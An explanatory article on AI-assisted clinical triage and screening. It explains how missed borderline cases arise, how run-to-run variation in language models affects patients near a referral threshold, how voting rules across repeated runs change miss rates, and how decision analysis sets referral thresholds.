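# AI-assisted clinical screening: missed borderline cases and the case for human review

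## Automated screening, missed cases and what makes a case borderline

AI-assisted clinical screening uses software to decide, or help decide, which patients a health service sees, how soon it sees them, and which it sends home with advice. Some of this software follows fixed rules, such as the set question trees used by England's NHS 111 service. Newer systems use large language models, which can process a patient's own words. Both kinds can refer people who do not need it and miss people who do. Missing an ill patient usually does more harm than making an unnecessary referral, and is much harder to detect afterwards.

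A hypothetical 34-year-old woman opens her general practice's online form on a Monday morning. She types that she has had a dull ache around her navel since the night before, feels sick and did not want breakfast. Without AI, her message joins a queue. Online forms go straight to the practice with no way of marking the urgent ones, according to the registry entry for the trial *AI triage in general practice* (2024), so she may wait behind a request for a sick note. With AI, a language model sorts her message into one of a few categories, perhaps after some follow-up questions. The instruction to the model can be simple. For *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, researchers asked ChatGPT-4 to label each message an emergency, urgent (48 to 72 hours) or non-urgent. The category then triggers an action. "Emergency" might bring up an instruction to call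 an ambulance, "urgent" might lead to a same-day appointment, and "self-care" might produce a page of advice and close the request.

Whether a clinician reads a patient's message depends on the service. In the NHS, final decisions in AI-supported triage remain subject to human review and full automation is not widespread, according to Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, the protocol for an evaluation now under way. The NHS App's new triage tool should reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and all users by April 2028, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* (July 2026). The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then either directs the patient to a service or gives clinicians the information they need to prioritise. According to an NHS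 blog post on the app's future, the triage "will include clinical review". It is unclear from either description whether a clinician looks at each patient the tool directs to a pharmacy or to self-care, and missed cases would be among those patients. There is no clinical review when people use a chatbot outside a health service, and Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, reports that 16% of US adults ask a chatbot for health advice at least monthly.

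Screening, in the strict sense, looks for a condition in people who mostly have not complained of it, as when a diabetes programme photographs all its patients' retinas. Triage sorts people who have asked for help by urgency. Referral means sending a patient on to a further service, and it can follow either screening or triage. The woman with the stomach ache is triaged first and perhaps referred afterwards. The distinction matters less for counting mistakes, because each process separates people who go on to further care from people who do not. A false negative, or missed case, is a patient who has the condition or needs the referral but whom the screen clears. Where a scale has several levels of urgency, clinicians call it under-triage when a patient is given too low a level and over-triage when the level is too high.

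### Measuring what a screen misses

Researchers judge whether a decision was wrong by comparing it with a reference standard, which may be a senior clinician's judgement of the same case or what later happened to the patient. Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of triage systems in emergency care*, treat every such standard as a proxy for the patient's true urgency, which nobody observes directly.

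Suppose that the standard is a good one, that 10,000 people go through a screen, and that 100 of them (1%) have the condition. The screen sorts them like this:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 50 | 99 | 149 |
| Not referred | 50 | 9,801 | 9,851 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the screen refers (here 50 out of 100, or 50%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not refer (9,801 out of 9,900, or 99%). The predictive values are calculated from the rows of the table. The positive predictive value is the chance that a referred person has the condition (50 out of 149, or about 34%). The negative predictive value is the chance that a person who is not referred does not have it (9,801 out of 9,851, or 99.5%).

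This tool is right in 98.5% of cases, although it misses half of the people who are sick. A tool that referred nobody would be right in 99%. A second tool, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, would be right in only 90% of cases, but it would miss 10 sick people instead of 50. It would also send 990 healthy people for an examination. Which tool a service should prefer depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a needless referral.

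The same pattern appears in human triage. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) covers 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California, where nurses sort patients on a five-level scale. Five emergency physicians and three nurses agreed which treatments and events mark a critically ill patient, and the team searched the records for them. By this standard, the nurses had under-triaged only 3.3% of all visits, but their sensitivity for high-acuity patients was just 65.9%. Patients that ill account for a small share of visits, so a service can overlook about a third of them with little effect on its overall error rate.

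Predictive values also change with the prevalence of the condition, even when the tool stays the same. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* compared a phone app's answers with professional triage of emergency patients. The app correctly identified 1,163 of 1,238 urgent patients (93.9%) but only 297 of 1,036 non-urgent ones (28.7%). More than half of the patients were urgent, and the app's negative predictive value, the share of "not urgent" answers that were correct, was 79.8%. If only 1% of patients were urgent, that figure would rise to 99.8%, even with the app's accuracy in each group unchanged. Buyers therefore need to know the prevalence behind any negative predictive value a supplier quotes.

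Studies of prediction models often lead with the area under the curve, which is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen well one. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and digital triage and found a pooled value of 0.874 for critical illness in adults. They warn that such a figure does not establish how a tool performs at the cut-off a clinic would use. They also modelled the effects of triage tools, using assumed prevalences and thresholds, and estimated 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits.

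### Three meanings of "borderline"

Misses cluster among cases that people call borderline, but the word covers several situations.

A case may be borderline because it lies near the referral threshold, the level of estimated risk above which a service refers. In diabetic eye screening, a doctor checks a photograph of the retina for damage to the small blood vessels and refers the patient to a specialist if the damage is sufficient. A patient with slight damage can fall on either side of the threshold. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes general practitioners who screened random patients from the same population but still seemed to apply different criteria, with the main split between two pairs of doctors. The uncertainty in these cases is mostly about where the threshold lies. The remedy is to choose the threshold deliberately, write it down,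 and examine cases just below it more closely.

Other cases are borderline because competent clinicians disagree about them. In *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool (Eye+Dot)* (Allen, Lim and colleagues, 2026), two ophthalmologists read the same symptom reports from 282 patients at an emergency eye clinic in Cambridge. At least one rated 76 patients urgent, but both did so for only 21, leaving 55 patients for whom a model has no agreed answer to match. The researchers cautiously used the higher rating as their reference standard. Requiring both doctors to agree would have reduced the number of urgent patients by nearly three-quarters. Moving the threshold will not resolve such disagreements, because the doctors differ about the patient's risk itself. More information might, such as findings from an examination instead of a written report. If it doesn't, the service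 needs more readers and a rule, set in advance, for handling disagreements between them.

The woman with the ache around her navel is borderline in another way, because early appendicitis often begins like this and so does a passing stomach upset. Over the following day, the pain of appendicitis tends to sharpen and move to the lower right. On Monday morning, three surgeons might reasonably agree, given what they know, that she can wait. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes patients at the middle level of the Korean triage scale similarly. They need no immediate emergency intervention but may deteriorate, and because they show few obvious critical signs, it takes a careful interview to distinguish them from patients at lower levels. A second clinician who reads the woman's message at the same hour will add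 little. How her symptoms change will be more informative, so the remedy is a call that evening or clear advice about which changes should bring her back.

One patient can be borderline in all these ways at once. Still, a service that sends every doubtful case to a second reader will use clinicians' time on some patients who instead needed a phone call the next day.

### How far triage staff agree

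A model takes over work that people already do inconsistently, and the fair comparison is with those people. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that luck would produce. If two raters give the same answer in a proportion *P*ₒ of cases, and chance alone would make them match in a proportion *P*ₑ, then

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Researchers call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, though these labels are only a convention. Triage studies often report a weighted kappa, which penalises a three-level disagreement between raters more heavily than a one-level disagreement.

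A weighted agreement score can make a triage scale look more reliable than it is. *Interrater Agreement Between Paramedic CTAS Scores and an Electronic CTAS Tool* (Slatter, Nippak and colleagues, 2026) compared the urgency levels that paramedics in eastern Ontario had given on 1,651 calls with an experienced paramedic's later ratings of the same records, made with a smartphone version of the five-level Canadian scale. The weighted kappa was 0.78, which counts as substantial. But the two ratings matched exactly in only 55% of calls, and 20% would be expected by chance, so the unweighted kappa is about 0.44. Agreement also varied widely by level. Of the calls that at least one rating placed at level 1, the most urgent, both ratings agreed on 82%. The same overlap was 28% at level 3 and 18% at level 4, the middle levels where a service decides who can safely wait.

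Other published figures for agreement between clinicians range from high to near zero. Pishbin, Ebrahimi and Mirhaghi (2019), in *Do physicians and nurses agree on triage levels in the emergency department?*, pooled 12 studies and found agreement of 0.756 between nurses and physicians. In an Istanbul hospital, Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026), in *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, found a kappa of 0.42 between nurses and paediatric specialists across 1,505 children. The nurses recognised only 48 of the 129 children whom the specialists judged critical. The two Cambridge ophthalmologists had a weighted kappa of 0.22 with each other, and the clinic's nurses had 0.06 with one of them and 0.01 with the other. Allen and colleagues attribute some of this low agreement to their narrow urgency bands. Kappa also tends to fall when one rater puts most patients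 in a single category, and these nurses rated 79% of patients urgent.

Some of the disagreement in live triage could arise because the nurse and the doctor see the patient at different moments. But raters also disagree on written cases, where everyone sees the same information. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Emergency Department Triage Using the Emergency Severity Index*, Mistry, Stewart De Ramirez and colleagues (2018) gave standard scenarios to 87 trained nurses in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The nurses matched the official answer 59.2% of the time, and experience made no difference to overall accuracy. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, raters agreed completely on three of the 30 written cases and spread nine across all four urgency levels. Because agreement varies so much between cases, an average agreement score is a poor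 guide to how far raters would agree on the particular patient a nurse or model is assessing.

### Why missed cases stay out of sight

False positives come to light in routine care, when a specialist examines the person referred and records that nothing is wrong, but nobody examines the people who screen negative. In the example of 10,000 people, the clinic would soon learn that 99 of its 149 referrals were needless. The 50 missed patients would be among the 9,851 people whom no one had looked at again. If the clinic called back 200 of those people at random, it could expect to find one missed case, and there would be more than a one-in-three chance of finding none. Staff who see only the false positives may well conclude that the screen refers too many people and press for a higher threshold.

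Some missed patients reappear later. For example, a woman with a stomach ache might fill in her practice's online form on Monday, get advice to rest and drink fluids, and reach a hospital on Wednesday with a burst appendix. But the hospital may keep separate records from her practice, so staff there may not know about Monday's advice. Other patients recover unaided, decline slowly or find another doctor, and the original service never finds out.

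Research can overlook missed cases in much the same way. In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, a study from Riyadh, a consultant reviewed only the patients on whom the AI and the triage physician had disagreed. When both underrated how ill a patient was, the study recorded agreement. Using staff decisions as the reference standard can hide misses too. Lee and colleagues scored their models against the levels that nurses had assigned, then asked emergency physicians to recheck 50 of the cases. The physicians disagreed with the nurses on four, and in all four the nurse had rated the patient too low. In those cases, the scoring would have counted a model as correct for repeating the nurse's mistake and wrong for choosing the physicians' level.

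Later outcomes are a better standard if someone follows the patient long enough. Sax and colleagues looked for critical events only during the emergency visit, from arrival to discharge or admission. Their count of under-triage would not include a patient who was sent home and collapsed the next day.

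## Why a model answers the same case differently, and which patients that misses

If the woman with the ache around her navel sends the same message twice, a language model may advise self-care the first time and offer a same-day appointment the second. Two nurses might also differ over her, but here the same model gives both answers. A model's repeat-run agreement is the share of cases on which it gives the same decision when run again on the same text. The model normally runs only once for each patient, so if its answers to a case vary, chance partly determines whether it misses that patient.

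### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens. If a token has probability *p* at a temperature of 1, the chance of drawing it at temperature *T* is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*.

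Suppose the model is about to name a category, and "urgent" has a probability of 60% and "routine" 40%. At a temperature of 1, "routine" comes up in about 40% of runs. At 0.5, the software squares the probabilities to get 0.36 and 0.16, then rescales them to sum to 1, so "routine" comes up in about 31% of runs. At zero, the software takes the most likely token, which is "urgent" every time. Many models write out their reasoning before they name a category. This can take hundreds of random token choices, and an early one can affect all the later ones.

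Even at temperature zero, a model can answer the same case differently because the probabilities it calculates vary slightly between runs. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. With rounding to three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 + 4 makes 1,000 if you add from the left, because each 4 is lost in the rounding, but 1,010 if you add the two 4s first. AI servers process many users' requests together in batches to save time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds its numbers. A patient's message may therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is.

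*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that differences in only the last digits of a model's calculations can change its output when the two leading tokens have nearly equal scores. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much probabilities moved when four fairly small models answered general-knowledge questions in batches of 2 to 16. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved by similar amounts, and those near 0 or 1 moved much less. Batching is therefore very unlikely to change the answer for a patient whom the model rates urgent with 99% probability, but it might change the answer for one at 50%.

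In triage the effect looks small. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias, had Gemini 3 Flash assign urgency levels to 499 vignettes (written descriptions of patients) twice at temperature zero. The level changed for two vignettes, each by one step. Organisations that run their own models can remove the effect with software that fixes the order of the sums, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slows them by about 34% on average.

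Repeat-run tests keep the text the same, but patients describe the same complaint in many ways. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares repeated and reworded requests for Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The task was to judge which of two replies was better. Jev's decision never changed in 96 repeated requests, but it changed for four of 48 paraphrases. Swapping the order of the two replies also reversed some verdicts. All 23 of GPT-6's reversals came at below 90% confidence, as expected for close calls. However, 70% of Qwen3.5's reversals came at 90% confidence or more, so a confident answer can still depend on how the input is arranged.

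The order of information matters in triage too. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) gave six models growing portions of a nurse's conversation with a patient, starting with the main complaint. The models anchored on that complaint, and further evidence did not improve their triage. Relatives' remarks and the required answer format can also change a model's answer.

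The model behind a product can also change without notice. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three chatbots the same questions about lung and breathing problems twice, about ten days apart. The researchers could see only the model name on the screen, and the supplier could have changed the exact version, the hidden instructions or the temperature between rounds, so they did not attribute the differences to chance alone. Customers who connect their own software to a model have more control, but may not have full control. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used language models to grade written work and asked for a temperature of zero. One model accepted only a temperature of 1, and an intermediary spread requests for another across 11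 hosting companies.

Resubmitting a patient's message reveals only some of this variation. Each run brings new random draws and perhaps a different batch, but her wording stays the same, as does the model version until the next update. If a phrase happens to make her sound less ill, it will do so in every run.

### A threshold with noise

Some simple arithmetic shows which patients are most exposed. Treat the model's judgement of a case as a score. Over many runs the case averages a score of *s*, but on any single run a random error moves it up or down. Assume that these errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and spread (standard deviation) σ. The service refers the patient if the score on that run reaches the referral threshold, *t*. For someone who needs referral, the chance of a miss on one run is

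P(miss) = Φ((*t* − *s*) / σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. A chatbot that just writes "urgent" shows no score, but the probability it gives to that word plays much the same part.

Suppose a patient's score varies between runs with a standard deviation σ of 0.5, in arbitrary units. If a patient who needs referral has an average score 1.0 above the threshold, or two standard deviations, the model misses her on 2% of runs. A second patient needs referral just as much, but his average score is only 0.25 above the threshold, so the model misses him on 31% of runs. A third patient also needs referral, but the model misreads her case and gives her an average score 0.25 below the threshold. It misses her on 69% of runs and refers her on the other 31% only because random variation pushes her score above the threshold.

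Reducing the noise therefore helps some patients and harms others. If a lower temperature halved σ to 0.25, the miss rate would fall from 31% to 16% for the man just above the threshold but rise from 69% to 84% for the woman just below it. With no noise, his miss rate would be 0% and hers would be 100%.

An update that changed the scores themselves would have a different effect. If a new version scored every patient 0.25 lower, with σ still at 0.5, the miss rate would rise from 31% to 50% for the man just above the threshold, and from 2% to 7% for the clear case. A service that only compared repeated runs of the new version would not detect the shift, because every run would be lowered by the same amount.

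The same arithmetic shows that agreement between repeat runs reveals little about safety, because it depends on how far a patient's score is from the threshold, not on which side it falls. Three runs all give the same decision 93% of the time for a patient who scores 1.0 above the threshold, and just as often for an equally ill patient whom the model wrongly scores 1.0 below it. Agreement drops to 36% for patients who score 0.25 above or below the threshold.

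How often two runs disagree also depends heavily on the choice of test cases. If nine cases in ten lie 1.0 from the threshold and the tenth lies 0.25 from it, two runs would disagree on about 8% of cases, and roughly half of those disagreements would come from the cases closer to the threshold. A test set with few cases near the threshold will make almost any model look consistent.

### Running the case three times

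One remedy is to run each case several times and combine the answers, using a set rule for disagreements. The cautious rule is to refer the patient if any run flags them, while a majority vote requires at least two runs out of three. *LLM-Assisted Interpretation of Kinematic Gait Data in Children with Cerebral Palsy* used a majority vote in a pilot study of eight children, where the model answered yes, no or "need more information" to 40 questions per child. If the three runs gave three different answers, the researchers recorded the item as inconclusive.

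With σ at 0.5 and errors that are independent from run to run, the rules perform like this:

| Patient and average score | One run | Refer if any of three runs says so | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs referral, 1.0 above threshold: chance of a miss | 2% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Needs referral, 0.25 above: chance of a miss | 31% | 3% | 23% |
| Needs referral, wrongly scored 0.25 below: chance of a miss | 69% | 33% | 77% |
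| Needs referral, wrongly scored 1.0 below: chance of a miss | 98% | 93% | 99.8% |
| Healthy, 0.25 below: chance of a needless referral | 31% | 67% | 23% |

Referring a patient when any run is positive cuts the miss rate from 31% to 3% for the man just above the threshold. The drawback is that the service would also refer 67% of healthy people just below the threshold. It would refer the same share of ill patients with that score, because the rule does not distinguish them from the healthy ones.

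Much of the gain comes from having three chances to refer, which acts like a lower threshold. A service could instead run the model once and lower the threshold until it missed only 3% of patients like the man just above the old threshold, but it would then refer 81% of the healthy people just below it. Three runs with the cautious rule refer fewer of those healthy people because the extra runs add some information. Averaging the three scores and then lowering the threshold refers fewer still, 56%, but requires a model that reports scores.

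A majority vote produces fewer false alarms among healthy patients, but it does much less to prevent missed cases among ill ones. It lowers the 31% miss rate only to 23%, and for the patient whom the model has misread, it raises the rate from 69% to 77%. With 11 runs, the gap would widen further, to 9% and 91%. Majority voting reduces random error but reinforces systematic error, because the vote converges on the model's most frequent answer.

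Polling different models often doesn't avoid this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined three language models' verdicts on the grading decisions where Jev was most confidently wrong. Of those verdicts, 96% repeated Jev's error, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the mistakes were independent. The material was mostly student work and chatbot replies, so the overlap could be smaller in triage, but a service should measure it on its own cases before relying on a second model as an independent check.

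### Repeat-run tests

If the noise model is roughly right, answers should change mostly on close calls. Rao and Callison-Burch had an automated grader, Jev, mark 819 points in students' chemistry answers five times each. About 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, and all of those had an average probability between 40% and 60%. Verdicts near 50% were also the least accurate. On a larger set of chemistry answers, Jev was wrong on 46% of the decisions nearest 50%, but on fewer than 10% of those where it gave a probability above 90% or below 10%.

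An average can hide the fact that changed answers are concentrated in certain cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models repeatedly judged pairs of answers to 29 questions at a temperature of 1. About 14% of verdicts changed on a rerun, but many questions produced no changes, while others came close to a coin toss. Even when a model repeats its decision, the underlying probability can change. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that five models of Jev's type repeated their decision on 96% to 100% of 50 items, but that small shifts in the probabilities add noise to any result that depends on a cut-off. A clinic that refers everyone above a 10% risk would be relying on such a cut-off.

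Tests on clinical cases have found more variation. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), Cai, Bi and colleagues wrote 50 vignettes in Chinese, half of them emergencies such as a twisted testicle or an infected, blocked kidney. In August 2026, they submitted each vignette three times, in separate conversations, to six chatbots at default settings. Two urologists then classified all 900 replies as advising emergency care, a routine outpatient visit or observation at home. All three replies fell into the same category for 78% of vignettes with Claude Opus 4.8, the lowest share, and 96% with Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant. The other four chatbots (Kimi 3.0, DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8-MAX and GPT-5.6 Sol) were between 84% and 94%.

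The models missed few emergencies. Cai and colleagues counted an emergency as under-triaged if even one of the three runs advised less urgent care. By this worst-case measure, four of the models missed none of the 25 emergencies, Kimi missed one (4%) and Claude missed three (12%). With only 25 cases, zero misses is still compatible with a true miss rate as high as 11%.

A majority vote across the three runs would have corrected Kimi's single miss, which came on only one run. Claude's five wrong replies were spread over three vignettes, so Claude must have answered at least one of them wrongly on two or more runs. A majority vote would still have missed that emergency.

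All six models were weaker at the lower boundary, between an outpatient visit and staying at home. Depending on the model, 12% to 21% of replies about patients who needed a routine appointment gave the wrong advice. DeepSeek, Qwen and Claude never sent a non-emergency to the emergency department, so all their errors on these patients were advice to stay at home. Those errors are also missed referrals, though less dangerous ones. For patients who could safely have stayed at home, 12% to 48% of replies were wrong. Few clear signs separate a patient who should book an appointment from one who can wait, whereas a twisted testicle has well-known warning signs that clearly mark it as an emergency.

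Two other studies used questions in the words of patients or their relatives. In the first, Xiao and colleagues submitted 150 respiratory questions in two rounds in July 2026, and physicians judged whether the two answers would lead a patient to do the same thing. In the second, *Large language models for late-life depression* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), psychiatrists made the same judgment for 30 of the 90 questions about depression in older people. A major change in urgency meant a difference of at least two levels on a five-level scale, or a switch between emergency care and routine or home care.

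| Questions repeated | Model | Same clinical advice both times | Major change in urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 respiratory | ChatGPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 2 questions (1.3%) |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.3% | 5 (3.3%) |
| | Grok 4.1 | 84.7% | 8 (5.3%) |
| 30 on late-life depression | ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 90.0% | 1 (3.3%) |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.3% | 2 (6.7%) |
| | Doubao (Seed2.0 Pro) | 73.3% | 4 (13.3%) |

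Agreement was lower for depression, where a good answer often depends on indirect signs such as self-neglect or refusing food. But with only 30 questions, one changed answer shifts the agreement rate by more than three percentage points, so the difference between the studies could be due to chance. Both sets also contained equal numbers of low-, moderate- and high-risk questions, whereas an ordinary day's messages would include far fewer emergencies, so answers might change at quite different rates in practice.

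The respiratory results also show that a model's accuracy score can stay stable while its advice on individual cases changes. Physicians rated 111 of Grok's 150 answers acceptable in the first round and 108 in the second. However, the agreement between rounds (a kappa of 0.59) implies that roughly two dozen answers moved from acceptable to unacceptable or back. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the total, but a patient who received a worse answer would not be helped by another patient's better one.

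Part of the variation depends on how developers build the system around the model. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a triage system that grounds the model's decisions in written guidelines. Over ten runs, it gave the reference urgency every time for 47 of 50 scenarios and at least once for the other three. A comparison system that searched the web changed its answer on 13 of the 50, perhaps because its searches did not always return the same pages.

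Real records are longer and messier than vignettes. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the coded records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside and asked it to flag anyone whose medicines needed attention. A clinician reviewed 277 of the cases and judged that 206 patients had a real problem. The model had flagged all 206.

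The model's perfect score, catching all 206 patients, came from a single run. When the team ran the model ten times per patient, it flagged a previously flagged patient again 96.4% of the time. At that rate, Normand and colleagues would expect another run to catch about 199 of the 206 and miss seven. The clinician also saw the model's output while judging each case, which probably made the two agree more often than they would have independently.

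The model's answers were much less consistent for patients it had not flagged at first, who stayed unflagged on only 62.9% of later runs. The clinician thought that none of the unflagged patients in the review needed a change, so most new flags would have been false alarms. Referring every patient flagged on any run would therefore lead to many unnecessary referrals. Three further runs would flag at least 37% of these patients if the same ones were flagged each time, and up to 75% if all were equally likely to be flagged.

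The flag also varied less across runs than any other part of the output. A second model scored each review from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the clinician's findings. On average, a patient's best and worst scores across the ten runs differed by 0.55. A practice could therefore run the same patient's case twice and get the same flag with quite different reasons and proposals.

Some systems also place orders in the patient's record, where staff can easily overlook a missing order, such as a referral, because nothing prompts them to look for it. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models five times on each of 50 simulated tasks. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, placed an order at least once in 43 tasks, but in 26 of those it placed one on some runs and none on others. At 0.05, this happened in only one task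 out of 21. Some tasks correctly called for no order, so not every omission was an error, and the researchers do not claim that these rates apply to other models.

### Consistent and wrong

Other errors come from how a model reads a type of case, and these can recur regardless of random variation between runs. Normand and colleagues identified 178 failures in 148 patients. Only 14% were errors of fact. In the rest, the model misjudged the patient's circumstances or how care works in practice. For example, an 80-year-old woman with frailty and heart failure had stopped four heart medicines nine months earlier. The model treated each one as an omission and advised restarting them all, which the clinician considered inappropriate. The same kinds of failure persisted across several models and settings.

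The clearest gap between agreement and safety comes from *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026), which tested gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Harada combined Japanese symptom descriptions with invented personas and had the model choose one of ten actions, from resting to calling an ambulance. Six of the scenarios were urgent, including a sudden severe headache and a swollen face or lips with throat discomfort, and almost all of them called for an emergency department or an ambulance. Harada ran the cases at temperatures of 0 and 1, with the persona written either as a short narrative or as a structured list.

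Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised agreement on the urgent cases (the average share of runs that gave the most common action) from 0.44 to 0.91 with the narrative version and from 0.46 to 0.93 with the list. The model still under-triaged 100% of the urgent cases at 0, compared with 99.7% to 100% at 1. It usually advised self-care for the headache and the swelling.

In the noise model, these cases scored so far below the threshold that random error almost never lifted them over it. Agreement was low at a temperature of 1 because the model switched between actions, nearly all of them too mild. Lowering the temperature made it settle on one of those actions. Neither a majority vote nor the cautious rule would have caught more than a few of these patients.

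The miss rate is weak evidence of how current products perform. The instructions told the model to act as a layperson, not a clinician, which may have made its advice milder. Harada also set the acceptable actions from the published literature rather than having clinicians judge each case. Newer models do far better on urgent cases, as the urology results show. But ChatGPT-5.5, the most consistent of the three chatbots in the respiratory study, under-triaged four of the 50 high-risk questions in the first round. Xiao and colleagues point out that their measure counts two equally unsafe answers as consistent.

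## How many missed cases a referral system can accept

A service can reduce the number of ill patients a model misses by instructing it to refer more readily, but only referring every patient guarantees that none are missed. With any other setting, the service accepts some missed cases in return for fewer needless referrals, and someone has to decide how many needless referrals are worth making to avoid one missed case.

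### The referral threshold

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, used decision analysis to work out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should act on it. The same reasoning gives a threshold for referral. Let *p* be the probability that the woman with the ache around her navel has appendicitis. If she has it, a same-day referral brings her a benefit, *B*. If she does not, the referral does her some harm, *H*, such as a lost day's work and perhaps a scan. Over many patients like her, the average benefit of referring is *pB* and the average harm is (1 − *p*)*H*. Referral is worthwhile when

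*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

which rearranges to

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If the benefit is 50 times the harm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If it is 10 times the harm, the threshold is about 9%, and if it is 200 times, about 0.5%.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, define *B* as the difference between treating and not treating someone who has the disease. So *B* includes only the part of the harm from a burst appendix that a referral on Monday would prevent. If clear advice would bring the woman back on Tuesday, before the appendix bursts, *B* is smaller and the threshold is higher. A weak treatment also raises the threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug to prevent heart attacks that, in 1% of patients, causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack.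 If the drug prevents one heart attack in ten, it is worth taking only when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevents one in five, the threshold falls to 5%.

Triage researchers often classify a patient as urgent based on what happened later, such as admission to intensive care. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the standard formula then counts the bad outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the benefit. They instead divide the harm of treatment by the share of bad outcomes the treatment prevents, as in the heart drug example. They also report that few doctors use the threshold model, because its thresholds tend to look implausibly far from those seen in practice.

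A triage scale needs several thresholds because sending an ambulance has different harms and benefits from booking an appointment. A tool that checks for several diseases may need a threshold for each disease. DERM, software that examines photographs of skin lesions, reports the most dangerous diagnosis whose threshold the lesion crosses, even when another diagnosis is more likely. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas et al., 2023) gives the example of a lesion that DERM labels a melanoma even though it is probably a harmless growth.

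All this assumes that the tool's probabilities are right. If a faulty model divided every risk by ten, it would still rank patients in the same order, so its area under the curve would not change. But as Vickers and colleagues point out, it would report a 40% risk of cancer as 4%. When a chatbot returns only a category, its training and instructions produce some threshold, though nobody has chosen it. A service can measure the effect of a more cautious instruction by running the same cases under both versions and counting the extra cases found and the extra needless referrals.

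The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS in England, set an explicit referral threshold in *Suspected cancer* (2015). The guideline recommends urgent referral when symptoms carry a cancer risk of at least 3%. Few recommendations in the previous guideline covered symptoms with a risk below 5%. NICE says the guideline group weighed the clinical harms and financial costs of referring more people. The group chose a lower threshold for children but did not specify a number. By the formula, a 3% threshold treats one missed cancer as equal in harm to about 32 needless referrals, whereas 5% implies 19. The 3% figure is a pragmatic consensus, according to NICE, and was not derived from measurements of these harms.

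Lowering the threshold further could slightly increase the number of patients who qualify for urgent investigation, or more than double it. Moore, Price and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of changing risk thresholds on the number of people*, searched the records of 150,921 English adults aged 40 or over for signs of 11 cancers. At a threshold of 2%, about 8% more patients would qualify than at 3%. At 1%, 136% more would qualify, because many common symptoms carry a risk between 1% and 2%. For cancers of the oesophagus and stomach alone, the number would rise from 211 to 5,044.

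### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) turned the threshold into a way of comparing tools. Net benefit is the number of true cases a tool refers, minus its needless referrals converted into the same unit:

net benefit = true cases referred − needless referrals × (*H* / *B*)

Researchers usually divide the result by the number of people screened. The ratio *H*/*B* equals the odds at the threshold, so at a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, and nine needless referrals cancel out the benefit of finding one case. A net benefit of 70 is equivalent to finding 70 ill people with no needless referrals.

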